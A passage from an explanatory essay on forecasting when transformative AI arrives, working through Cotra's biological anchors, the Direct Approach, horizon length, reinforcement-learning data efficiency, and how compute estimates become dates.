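2. If a person wrote it, each token shifts the odds towards the right answer by a certain average amount. Measured in natural logarithms, this amount is the gap between the model's loss and the floor, provided that the floor E is the true unpredictability of human writing.
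3. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs a total shift of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. The number of tokens needed is therefore about 4.6 divided by the gap. Chinchilla's loss was roughly 0.16 above the floor, so an ideal judge would need about 30 tokens.
4. People are worse judges than this and need more text to be equally sure. The forecaster estimates how much more and adjusts the target.
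5. The forecaster chooses how long the model should escape detection, works out the gap this requires, and uses the scaling law to find the cheapest combination of parameters and tokens that achieves it.

The table applies the corrected Chinchilla constants to three lengths of text.

| Tokens an ideal judge needs | Gap above the floor | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
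| 100 | 0.046 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | 0.0046 | 1.9 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 10,000 | 0.00046 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 9 × 10^37 |

Each tenfold increase in length takes about 540 times as much data and 400,000 times as much compute. If Liu and Gore are right that both exponents are one third, the factors are 1,000 and a million. The adjustment for human judges therefore has a large effect. If a person needs ten times as much text as an ideal judge, a model that can fool people for 10,000 tokens only has to fool an ideal judge for 1,000, so it belongs in the middle row instead of the bottom one.

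Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound on the compute required. A model that no reader can distinguish from a scientist over the length of a paper could presumably do the scientist's written work, so that much training should be enough, though it may be far more than necessary. A reader might recognise a model by its style even if its science is excellent, and training methods other than predicting text might produce a capable scientist with less compute. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, the bound replaces Cotra's biological anchors, and the user combines it with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when transformative AI will arrive.

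The method no longer needs an estimate of the brain's computation, but it depends on the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The floor is hard to measure because every existing model's loss is still above it. On the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues got a floor of 0.45 with the Chinchilla law and 0.03 with their own. They explain that the runs determine the total loss but not how much of it is the floor. The two published fits to the Chinchilla runs also have different floors, 1.69 and 1.82. If human text were as predictable as 1.69 implies, but models levelled off at 1.82, an ideal judge could tell any model's text from human text within about 40 tokens, however large the model was.

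The other constants don't extrapolate well either. Using the constants Hoffmann's team originally published would raise the requirement in the middle row of the table about a hundredfold, to 2 × 10^18 training tokens.

It is also debatable whether writing that is indistinguishable from human writing is sufficient. The Chinchilla law describes average loss over a broad mixture of text, and a model can have a very low average loss but still get wrong the few tokens that a proof or an experiment depends on. Loss also measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote. When the model writes a paper, it has to continue from its own earlier sentences, including any mistakes, so it can drift away from human writing faster than one would expect from its loss. To apply the bound to research, a forecaster would need a scaling law for scientific text and evidence that the model's writing stays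 close to human writing over a whole paper.

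## Deciding how much experience counts as one data point

A scaling law predicts how many data points a model needs but not how much experience counts as one data point. That amount is the effective horizon length, H, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. Cotra's curve gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points for a brain-sized model. If H is one second, the total is about 20 million years of experience. If H is one year, the total is about 47,000 times the age of the universe, and the developer would need a huge number of copies of the model gathering experience in parallel.

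In next-word prediction the feedback is immediate, so at a reading speed of three tokens a second, each data point lasts a third of a subjective second. For a model that runs a company, feedback on its decisions about prices, hiring and products may take months or years. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Villalobos compares running a company with balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback takes less than a second, and puts the difference at up to eight orders of magnitude.

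Cotra's full definition, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, lists several things besides slow feedback that can make H long. The true measure of success may arrive rarely, the stand-ins for it may be noisy or biased, luck may affect the result, and some situations may be rare but very important. If a change to the model raised a company's chance of surviving its first year from 50% to 51%, it would take about 20,000 companies run by each version of the model to notice the difference, whereas a person can read 20,000 tokens in under two hours.

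Cotra divides the possible values of H, her largest uncertainty, into three bands. Each band covers three orders of magnitude, and she treats every tenfold range within a band as equally likely.

| Band | H in subjective seconds | In everyday units | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10^3 | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Medium | 10^3 to 10^6 | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours |
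| Long | 10^6 to 10^9 | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year |

The range runs from about the length of the shortest problems neural networks already solved in 2020 to longer than prehistoric people took to grow up and have children. Moving up one band multiplies the training compute by roughly a thousand.

### The argument from generation times

Cotra guessed that models trained on short data points could automate more than 5% of the paid work people do, or make it much more efficient. For customer service, she expected H to be shorter than a phone call, because much of what the model has to learn is to write sensible English, and a good reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. Booking appointments, finding citations and tying knots in a factory also divide naturally into short, repetitive pieces.

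Her argument for long data points applies to a single model that transforms the economy on its own. It has three steps:

1. Such a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, because it would need either to take over a wide range of jobs or to do the hardest parts of scientific research.
2. Gradient descent needs far more experience than a person to learn the same thing, and decades of use have not improved it dramatically. The developer would therefore have to rely on meta-learning.
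3. People's ability to learn quickly probably came from natural selection over hundreds of millions of generations, with an average length of several months or years. It might take about as much experience to tell which of two similar models learns more efficiently.

She describes generation time as a "naive" default and says the real figure could be much lower.

A developer who accepted the argument might put many copies of a model into rich simulated worlds, where they would compete and cooperate for several subjective years before the algorithm adjusted their parameters. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale with a game of hide-and-seek, in which the players developed strategies and counter-strategies they had not been taught. Or the model could spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person would then judge the result. Either way,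 the model would have to run at much more than human speed. At a thousand times that speed, a subjective year would take about nine hours.

It now looks doubtful that a transformative model must learn as efficiently as a person. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil, Cotra thought AI could probably speed up AI research even if it was worse than people at applying skills to new areas, as long as developers trained it directly for machine learning work. Erdil thought this weakness was one of the main reasons to expect AI to speed up the economy less. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forum post on software engineering, agrees that models with short task horizons could have a large impact, but expects them to be weaker at learning on the job and to help most with work that is easy to break into pieces. A model that has to replace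 any worker in any job may still need to learn efficiently.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) provides better evidence that gradient descent is inefficient. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to play video games and extrapolated the results to a network of unlimited size. Even that network would need 18 million interactions to score about 20 on StarPilot, a shooting game, which is about 10,000 times as many as a person needs. For a one-against-one version of Dota 2, they roughly estimated that the ratio was between 100 and 1,000. They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because people already know how to recognise objects when they start a game, while the networks started from nothing. Pretraining should narrow the gap.

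But meta-learning does not always require long data points, since language models learn to learn in context even when each data point is a single token. Cotra knew this about GPT-3, but pointed out that a person could do the tasks it learned this way in under a minute, so they fit a short horizon. The evidence from prompting therefore supports short data points for learning that takes minutes, but it doesn't show what is needed to train a model that gets steadily better at a job over several months.

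The comparison with generations is the weakest part of the argument. Natural selection depended on animals reproducing, but a developer can score a model as soon as there is performance to measure. An animal that is slow to learn which plants are poisonous may die in its first weeks, so differences in learning ability can become apparent long before a generation ends. A single generation is also a poor match for one data point because, in MacKay's model of sexual reproduction, it can add thousands of bits of useful information to the genes.

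Generation length is easy to measure in living species, but no known rule converts it into the amount of experience a developer needs. The age at which an animal breeds depends on predators, food and body size as well as on what its brain has to learn, whereas a firing rate at least describes something the brain does while it computes.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra gives several reasons why H could be much shorter than a generation. One is that people can judge a model's behaviour before seeing its consequences. Small children mostly act for immediate approval, but adults approve of homework and toothbrushing, whose benefits come much later. A developer can likewise reward steps that experienced people expect to work out well, or train the model to imitate experts. Recognising good behaviour may also take far fewer parameters than producing it. In that case, a modest number of human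 judgements could train a small model to score behaviour, which could then score the large model's behaviour as often as necessary.

This depends on someone knowing which steps lead to good results. A teacher knows that reading practice helps, but experienced managers often disagree about whether a company should enter a new market. If the managers are wrong, the model learns their mistakes.

People also reach long-term decisions through chains of short reasoning steps. Someone who decides to sell a company can explain that the offer was good because the company isn't worth more, and that it isn't worth more because winning new customers would be hard. A developer might train a model on single steps like these, have it combine a great many of them to reach a decision, and then train it to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind used essentially this method to train AlphaZero on board games.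 The program searched through possible moves, and its network learned to imitate the result of the search.

*Beyond The Last Horizon* describes something similar in human careers. Mark Zuckerberg did not practise building twenty-year companies before he built Facebook. He wrote a website, then raised money, then hired people, and changed his plans when something went wrong. AI Futures Project concludes that long projects require many skills for shorter tasks, plus the ability to combine them and learn new ones. If so, a model might need few examples of whole projects, though it would still need to combine the skills well.

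A model may also learn a rule from short problems that works on long ones. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on arithmetic with increasingly long numbers would eventually handle numbers of any length, because the rules of arithmetic are the most natural way to get all the answers right. She thought people must generalise like this to some extent, since they can plan more than a generation ahead even though natural selection acted once per generation. Arithmetic is a favourable case because its rules don't change as the numbers get longer, whereas a company with 10,000 employees has problems that a company with ten does not.

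Even where long examples are necessary, a few may be enough. Cotra imagines a robot with a complicated body that earns a reward only after moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is hard, but the robot gets feedback on it at every step. Choosing the direction takes 10,000 steps to pay off, but there is very little to learn. If the robot needs N short data points and M long ones, the average length is:

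(N × 1 + M × 10,000) ÷ (N + M)

With one long data point for every million short ones, the average length is about 1.01 steps, and with one for every 99, it is about 101. OpenAI Five, for example, trained with a horizon of only about 2 minutes, although a game of Dota 2 takes about 20. It won largely through fast, precise fighting, and its strategy over the whole game was mediocre.

Some valuable jobs already consist of fairly short episodes. A venture capitalist studies a company, decides whether to invest, and moves on to the next, and parts of law and medicine are similar. The result of an investment may take years to arrive, but the model doesn't have to keep running in the meantime. If the environment takes much less computation than the model, the long delay adds little to the computation needed for training, though the developer still has to simulate the outcome or wait for it.

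Cotra thought these methods would need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and were more likely to reduce H to a few subjective minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She soon became more optimistic about them. The possibility of training on short data points was one of the main reasons her dates were earlier in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

Astral Codex Ten favours a horizon of hours to days, partly because it treats H as how far ahead a model can plan. It rules out the shortest band because models can already do tasks that take people hours, according to METR's task time horizon. But that metric measures the length of task a model can complete, not the length of the data points it trained on. A model that trained mostly on single tokens and can do an hour's work is, if anything, evidence that training on short data points can be enough to learn long tasks.

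### Averaging over a mixture

A transformative model would probably learn some things from short data points and others from long ones, so H has to be an average. Cotra describes three views of what that average might be. On one, the model learns nearly everything by predicting text or other data and needs only a little extra training for the rest. On another, some fixed share of the data, such as 1% or 10%, has to consist of very long data points. Even if only 1% of the data points lasted a year each, the average would be at least 3.7 days.

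On the view in between, the model learns part of what it needs for longer tasks from short data points, so it needs fewer data points at each longer duration. She models this with a single number, q. A share q of the data points last 1 second, a share q of the rest last 10 seconds, a share q of those still left last 100 seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds, or 32 years. This calculation matches her results if all the data points that remain at the end have the longest duration.

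| Length of data point | Share at q = 0.8 | Seconds added to the average | Share at q = 0.2 | Seconds added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 80% | 0.8 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 10 seconds | 16% | 1.6 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 100 seconds | 3.2% | 3.2 | 12.8% | 12.8 |
| 10^3 to 10^8 seconds | 0.8% | 403 | 37.8% | 3.8 million |
| 10^9 seconds | 0.00005% | 512 | 13.4% | 134 million |
| Average | | 921 seconds, or 15 minutes | | 138 million seconds, or 4.4 years |

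Changing q from 0.8 to 0.2 makes the average about 150,000 times longer. Each time the length increases tenfold, the number of data points is multiplied by 1 − q, so their total contribution to the average is multiplied by 10 × (1 − q). This factor is 2 at q = 0.8 and 8 at q = 0.2, so in both cases the contributions grow with length. They shrink only if q is above 0.9, and at exactly 0.9 the average is 9 seconds.

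At q = 0.8, about one data point in two million lasts 32 years, and these account for over half of the average length. A model that needs 6.5 × 10^14 data points would still need more than 300 million of them. If the longest useful data point were 12 days instead, the average would fall from 15 minutes to under 2 minutes. So even someone who thinks models learn mostly from short data points has to choose a maximum length.

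*Beyond The Last Horizon* guesses that AI training is roughly 90% next-token prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. These shares happen to match the pattern for q = 0.9, although the tasks do not get longer by exact factors of ten. The shares describe how developers trained models at the time, which depended partly on which tasks were easy to grade. A transformative model might need a different mixture.

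When Cotra began her research, she leaned towards thinking that long data points dominate, but she ended up very uncertain. No one has measured q for a transformative model, and people's different intuitions about it were an important cause of disagreement in her conversations about timelines.

### Experiments with reinforcement learning

Researchers can at least lengthen the horizon of a simple task and measure how much more data a network needs. Hilton and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step the network saw a random digit, guessed what it was, and immediately received a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The digits were independent, so no guess affected any later reward.

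The researchers then made the training algorithm credit each guess with later rewards as well. A reward counted for less the later it came, at a rate set by a number h, which they varied from 1 to 256. At h = 1, the algorithm credited each guess only with its own reward, which is correct for this task. At higher values, it also counted rewards unrelated to the guess, which added noise to the estimate of which way to shift the parameters. Averaging out twice as much noise takes twice as much data.

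They measured how many interactions the network needed to get 99% of the digits right. As their theory predicted, the results were close to a straight line:

Interactions needed = a + b × h

Here a is the amount of data the task itself requires, and b is the extra data for each additional step of horizon. The fit was worse for large networks and short horizons. At the shortest horizons, the number of interactions fell as h rose, and the researchers suspected that poor training settings caused this.

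The constant a matters a lot at short horizons. If it is 100 times as large as b, raising h from 1 to 10 increases the data by only 9%, while raising it from 10,000 to 100,000 increases the data almost tenfold. A forecaster who assumed that data always grows in proportion to the horizon would overestimate the extra data needed at short horizons.

Hilton and colleagues explain that their horizon, h, differs from Cotra's, H. In their MNIST experiment, h is the number of steps over which the algorithm takes rewards into account. Cotra's H is a multiplier on the amount of data, so data is proportional to it by definition. H includes the effect of h, but also rare rewards, noise and anything else that makes feedback less useful. The experiment tested only one of these causes. It also left out exploration, since the network could get a reward at any step just by guessing. In a long project, a model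 may have to do many things right before it earns any reward.

The same researchers also measured how the best model size grows with compute on several games, which gives some idea of how large the multiplier can be. The exponents were nearly the same for MNIST with a horizon of 1 and for Dota 2, but a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2. Differences in computation per parameter may explain part of this gap, though the researchers did not think they could explain all of it. A gap of three orders of magnitude between a toy problem and a video game makes Cotra's range of nine orders, from a second to a lifetime, easier to believe, but it does not show where in that range running a company belongs.

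More recently, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, found scaling laws for two games, Starpilot and Craftax, that accurately predicted the results of training runs with up to 100 times as much compute. This makes it more plausible that a developer could measure the data requirement for a particular task, though games are still very different from projects that last for years.

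Villalobos tentatively concluded that forecasters cannot use horizon length for quantitative estimates. One way to find horizon length is to fit a scaling law to the task, but this takes so many careful experiments that he thought only a handful of organisations could do it, and only for training methods that already exist. The alternative is to estimate it from how long the feedback takes. This probably gives too high a figure, because people learn much of how to run a company from meetings, sales calls and monthly accounts, long before the company succeeds or fails. Nobody knows how to list these shorter lessons or how much each one contributes.

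Developers can also change how much long-horizon experience a task requires. They can pretrain the model on something else, or start with easy versions of the task and gradually make them harder (curriculum learning). H therefore depends on the training method as well as the task. Villalobos suggested dividing training into phases, each with its own horizon, and estimating the compute for each phase separately, but he had not tested the idea. Until someone does, he would keep a broad distribution like Cotra's and perhaps lean towards the shorter end, since developers have so far been good at turning long tasks into short learning problems.

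### Supervising every step or only the end

Some of this can be studied mathematically. When a language model works through a problem, it writes a chain of intermediate steps before giving its answer. A developer can train it on examples that show every step, or only the question and the final answer. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) examines how the number of examples needed depends on the length of the chain, T.

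In the model, an unknown rule takes everything written so far and produces the next symbol. Applying the rule T times gives a chain of symbols, and the last one is the answer. The learner must predict the answers to new questions. The results assume that the set of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the rules can fit.

If the examples show every step, the number of examples needed does not depend on T. Longer chains require the learner to get each step right more reliably, but each example also contains more steps to learn from. If the examples show only the answer, the number needed can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the set of rules.

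These results count each whole chain as one example, and longer chains take more computation to process. If training shows every step, a chain of 1,000 steps needs no more examples than a single step, but each example is 1,000 times as long. If training shows only the answer, the worst case needs on the order of 1,000 times as many examples, each 1,000 times as long, so the total experience grows about a millionfold. In Cotra's terms, H would then be much longer than the task.

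*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) obtains a similar result for a learner that receives its examples one at a time. Both papers study rules that always produce the same next symbol from the same input, while language models usually choose their next token partly at random. For random rules, *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee that requires the learner's error at each step to be no larger than the total permitted error divided by the length of the chain. The guarantee therefore again depends on the chain's length, even when the examples show every step. This is an upper bound on the number of examples needed, so a learner may need fewer.

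*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, estimates how many more examples are needed when they show only the answer to a chain of steps and not the steps themselves. For a chain of n steps, none of them redundant, the estimate is about n ÷ ln n times as many, which is 6.7 times for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The thesis also reports measuring a factor of 6.7 in an experiment with 20-step chains.

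For models that learn from a fixed record of past attempts, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) concludes that scoring only the whole attempt, instead of each step, multiplies the data needed by the horizon, which is the number of steps in an attempt. Earlier work by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie had found the two kinds of scoring equivalent up to factors that grow as some power of the horizon. For a task with a million steps, even one factor of the horizon is a million.

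A model can sometimes learn which steps matter from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a model trained only on outcomes must learn information about its steps if the outcome depends closely on whether each step is correct. This is true of checking a proof, for example, because one false line makes the proof invalid. The guarantee doesn't hold when the connection is loose. A company can succeed despite many bad decisions, or fail because of a recession, so its outcome is weak evidence about any one decision.

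According to *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), longer demonstrations of expert work contain a wider variety of situations, so the model needs more of them to learn reliably. But cutting a demonstration short leaves the model with nothing to imitate in the later stages of a task. Under some conditions the best length is somewhere in between.

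### How much an outcome can teach

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, 2025) compares how much information a model can receive from pretraining and from reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token can provide up to 16 bits early on, and about 3 bits once the model has become good at predicting the next word. In reinforcement learning on tasks that the model either passes or fails, a whole attempt provides at most 1 bit, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90%, the average is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits.

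DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem, and a May 2025 update used about 23,000. When an attempt takes over 10,000 tokens, the model gets less than one bit of information for every 10,000 tokens it writes. Ord guessed that an attempt at a task that takes a person about an hour and a half might use a million tokens. The model would then get about a million times less information per token than in pretraining, and the gap grows as tasks get longer.

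A person would need about an hour to read 10,000 tokens and about four days without a break to read a million. If each attempt counts as one data point, both lengths fall in Cotra's medium band. Pretraining, at a third of a second per token, falls just below her short band. Developers have therefore already combined very short data points with ones that last hours or days.

Ord warns that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Developers can give partial credit for unfinished work, which may provide more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether a program works, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth very little.

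Reinforcement learning has nevertheless produced large improvements in mathematics and programming. Ord's best guess is that the low rate of information limits how broadly models learn more than it limits how well they do the tasks they practise. DeepMind's earlier game-playing programs became far better than people at particular games, but its Go program could not play noughts and crosses, and training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. If he is right, training only on outcomes could produce an excellent programmer without producing the general learner in Cotra's argument.

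Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* also estimates, from published test results, that using 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute typically improves a model as much as letting it use 100 times as much compute when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Ord's estimate is based on a few OpenAI models, so it is hard to extend to tasks that last months.

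A low rate of information does not by itself make training too expensive, because the model may need few outcomes after pretraining. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10^13 tokens of text and then on ten million attempts of a million tokens each. Only about one data point in a million is an attempt, but the attempts contain as many tokens as all the text, so the average data point is about two tokens long. If the model needed a billion attempts instead, it would process about 50 times as many tokens in total, even though 99.99% of its data points would still be single tokens.

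## Combining the inputs into a total and a date

With all the inputs chosen, the formula F × H × K × P^α gives the total for a brain-sized network. For the short-horizon hypothesis, with its median of 32 seconds, it comes to:

10^16 × 32 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

The table repeats the calculation for the other two horizons. A lifetime here is Cotra's billion seconds.

| Horizon | H | Experience, in subjective seconds | Experience, in lifetimes | Training FLOP | Cotra's median |
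|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^16 | 21 million | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^19 | 21 billion | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 1 year | 2 × 10^22 | 20 trillion | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

The long-horizon model needs roughly 200 times as many lifetimes as the approximately 100 billion people who have ever lived. Even if each data point lasted only one second, training would take 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 6.5 million times the computation of one brain in one lifetime. A factor of 10 comes from the model's higher rate of computation, and a factor of 650,000 comes from the extra experience.

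### Why Cotra's medians are lower

Cotra combined probability distributions for the inputs, rather than multiplying single values, and took the median of the result. This median was about 20 times lower than the worked total for the short horizon, 7 times lower for the medium and 2 times lower for the long.

Rounding may explain part of this pattern. The three hypotheses use the same distributions for everything except H, and the medians for H are about 1,000 times apart, so the totals should be about 1,000 times apart too. Cotra's are about 3,000 times apart. Epoch AI's summary gives 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37, which are about 300 times apart. True medians near 3 × 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 3 × 10^37 would fit both sets if Cotra and Epoch AI rounded in opposite directions. The worked totals would then be about seven times too high at every horizon.

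A constant factor-of-seven gap probably comes from the other inputs. The two methods would agree closely if each distribution were symmetrical on a log scale and centred on the value in the formula. F affects the total twice, so changing the median of its distribution from 10^16 to 3 × 10^15 would be enough to close the gap. Cotra's later cut to the probability of training runs that need little compute cannot explain the gap, because removing low values raises a median.

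Cotra also lists 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long band. This looks like a slip, since a band from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of about two months, but her stated median is one year.

### Weighting the hypotheses

Cotra then gave each hypothesis a probability of being the best guide to the minimum compute required.

| Hypothesis | Median FLOP | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
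| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | 100% |

Epoch AI's summary has 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long, but Cotra's own text has them the other way round.

She started from the long-horizon hypothesis, which she calls a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side. She thought there was an 80% chance that the compute it predicts would be enough. She could see how someone might put the probability at a third, but not much lower. The true requirement would be higher only if gradient descent could not find a transformative model at any affordable scale, or if the model had to be far larger than a brain or needed far more than about ten data points per parameter.

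She then divided the 80% among the long-horizon hypothesis and those that require less compute. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she found it easier to believe that developers could shorten a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six. She gave the short horizon 20%, partly because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute used in training. She thought a 25% chance that none of the hypotheses is enough would also be defensible, but she could not see a case for 50%. She assumed that if none is enough, transformative AI would not arrive this century.

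The running total reaches 50% in the middle of the medium-horizon hypothesis, so the median of the whole mixture should be near 3 × 10^34 FLOP. This estimate is rough because the distributions are wide and overlap.

The short, medium and long hypotheses together have 65% of the weight and differ only in H, so most of the weighting is a judgement about how long a data point lasts.

### An uncertainty budget

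The next table shows by how many orders of magnitude each input could change the total. The range for F uses Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain. The range for K and α covers exponents from 0.8 to 1.16, with the curve fixed at 10^11 parameters.

| Input | Range | Effect through computation per second | Effect through the amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, from the brain | 4 orders | 4 | 3.2 |
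| Parameters for a given F | 4 orders | 0 | 3.2 |
| K and α, the data law | Exponent of 0.8 to 1.16 | 0 | 1.3 |
| H, the length of a data point | 1 second to 32 years | 0 | 9 |

F appears in both columns because Cotra derives the parameter count from it. At an exponent of 0.8, four orders of magnitude in parameters correspond to 3.2 orders of magnitude in data points. The second row shows the uncertainty that remains about the parameter count once F is known.

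It would be misleading to add up all the effects, since the inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(7.2² + 3.2² + 1.3² + 9²) ≈ 12 orders of magnitude

If neuroscientists measured the brain's computation exactly and everyone agreed how much a model would need, the first term would disappear, but the combined uncertainty would fall only from 12 orders of magnitude to 9.6. Settling H would reduce it to 8.

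These figures are rough. The four ranges are not equally likely to contain the true value, and Cotra does not treat every value of H from a second to 32 years as equally plausible. The entry for the data law applies only to pretraining on text, and the figure could be much larger for training on long tasks.

### From compute to a year

The probability that transformative AI is affordable by a given year is the share of Cotra's distribution below the largest training run a developer could pay for that year.

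Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the values behind the affordability estimate. For 2025, Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion and, in her 2022 update, a dollar to buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. She expected spending to double and the price of compute to halve about every 2.5 years after 2025. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis.

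A simplified version, with 2.5 years for all three trends, shows how these become a date:

1. In 2025, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP.
2. Five years of better algorithms make each of those FLOP worth four of 2020's, which gives about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms. Forecasters call this adjusted amount effective compute.
3. Every 2.5 years after that, each trend contributes a factor of 2, so effective compute grows eightfold. That is 2.3-fold a year, or one order of magnitude every 2.8 years.
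4. Effective compute reaches Cotra's short-horizon median in about 2033, the medium in 2042 and the long in 2052.

The last date is too early, because by 2052 a single training run would cost nearly $2 trillion, well above Cotra's spending limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

Her full model gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The exact median was 2052, according to Epoch AI, and she rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

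The date is also sensitive to the growth assumptions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers on hardware prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and left her training requirement unchanged. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest reason was that the superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years.

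The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate had already passed that by 2023. They gave transformative AI only a 3.75% chance by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gives about 35%, so the model's result of 2090 does not represent what they believed. Hadshar adds that the model is very sensitive to the training requirement, and with a low enough requirement, even the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with very short timelines.

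### Whether the horizon matters

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the choice of horizon made little difference to Cotra's forecast and that her main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed about 30% a year, and the newer figure is 200%. Her main source was a study of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Alexander thinks this was misleading because most of the easy improvements on that task had already been found, while the frontier of AI still had plenty of room for improvement.

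He says the older models had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year. A 2025 review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, put the growth at 10.7-fold. The table converts orders of magnitude to years at both rates, and at the 2.3-fold rate from the simplified calculation. Seven orders separate Cotra's short and long medians, and about twelve separate GPT-3 from a transformative model in Alexander's account.

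| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years per order of magnitude | Years for 7 orders | Years for 12 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 2.8 | 19 | 33 |
| 3.6-fold | 1.8 | 13 | 22 |
| 10.7-fold | 1.0 | 7 | 12 |

One of Alexander's two reasons for his claim is that the high and low anchors cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Cotra's weights support this. She puts 35% of the probability on hypotheses that need less compute than the medium horizon, and 35% on those that need more or on none of the hypotheses. But the anchors cancel only because she chose nearly balanced weights. Someone confident in the short horizon would have a median about 3,000 times lower. Keeping one anchor also removes much of the spread, and with it much of the chance of a very early or very late date.

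His other reason is that, over twelve orders of magnitude, the differences between horizons matter little compared with algorithmic progress, whose effects are exponential. The table does not support this. Correcting the growth rate from 3.6 to 10.7 brings the end of the twelve orders forward by 10 years, while going from the short to the long horizon at the older rate delays it by 13. Even at the faster rate, the choice of horizon changes the date by 7 years, which is a long time in a forecast that now centres on the 2030s.

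He is right that faster growth makes any error in the requirement matter less. A tenfold mistake about data shifts the date by nearly three years at 2.3-fold annual growth and by about one year at 10.7-fold. Someone who accepts the medium horizon can also fairly attribute most of the error in Cotra's date to the growth rate.

Crox's recalculated date depends on the training requirement as well as on growth rates. With faster growth alone, the date was late 2034. It moved to about 2030 only after Crox also cut the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, on the grounds that AI systems could already do a small share of AI research. Alexander reports the 2030 date but attributes the change to the new growth figures.

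Horizon length and algorithmic progress also partly overlap. A training method that needs a tenth of the data makes each FLOP ten times as effective, so it counts as algorithmic progress in measures of effective compute. So does a method that provides feedback after an hour instead of a month. Cotra noted that a more accurate version of her model would make short horizons more probable over time. A forecaster who made that change and also used a growth rate measured on real models would have to avoid counting the same improvement twice.

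### Models that inherited the figure

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff and Epoch AI's GATE later used Cotra's method to estimate how much compute artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Davidson, whose median requirement was 10^36 FLOP, was mainly interested in how quickly AI would spread through the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he predicted AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. He also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which made his median date about ten years earlier than Cotra's.

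Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI investment and economic growth affect each other. Its default requirement for automating every task is 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41, both taken from Cotra.

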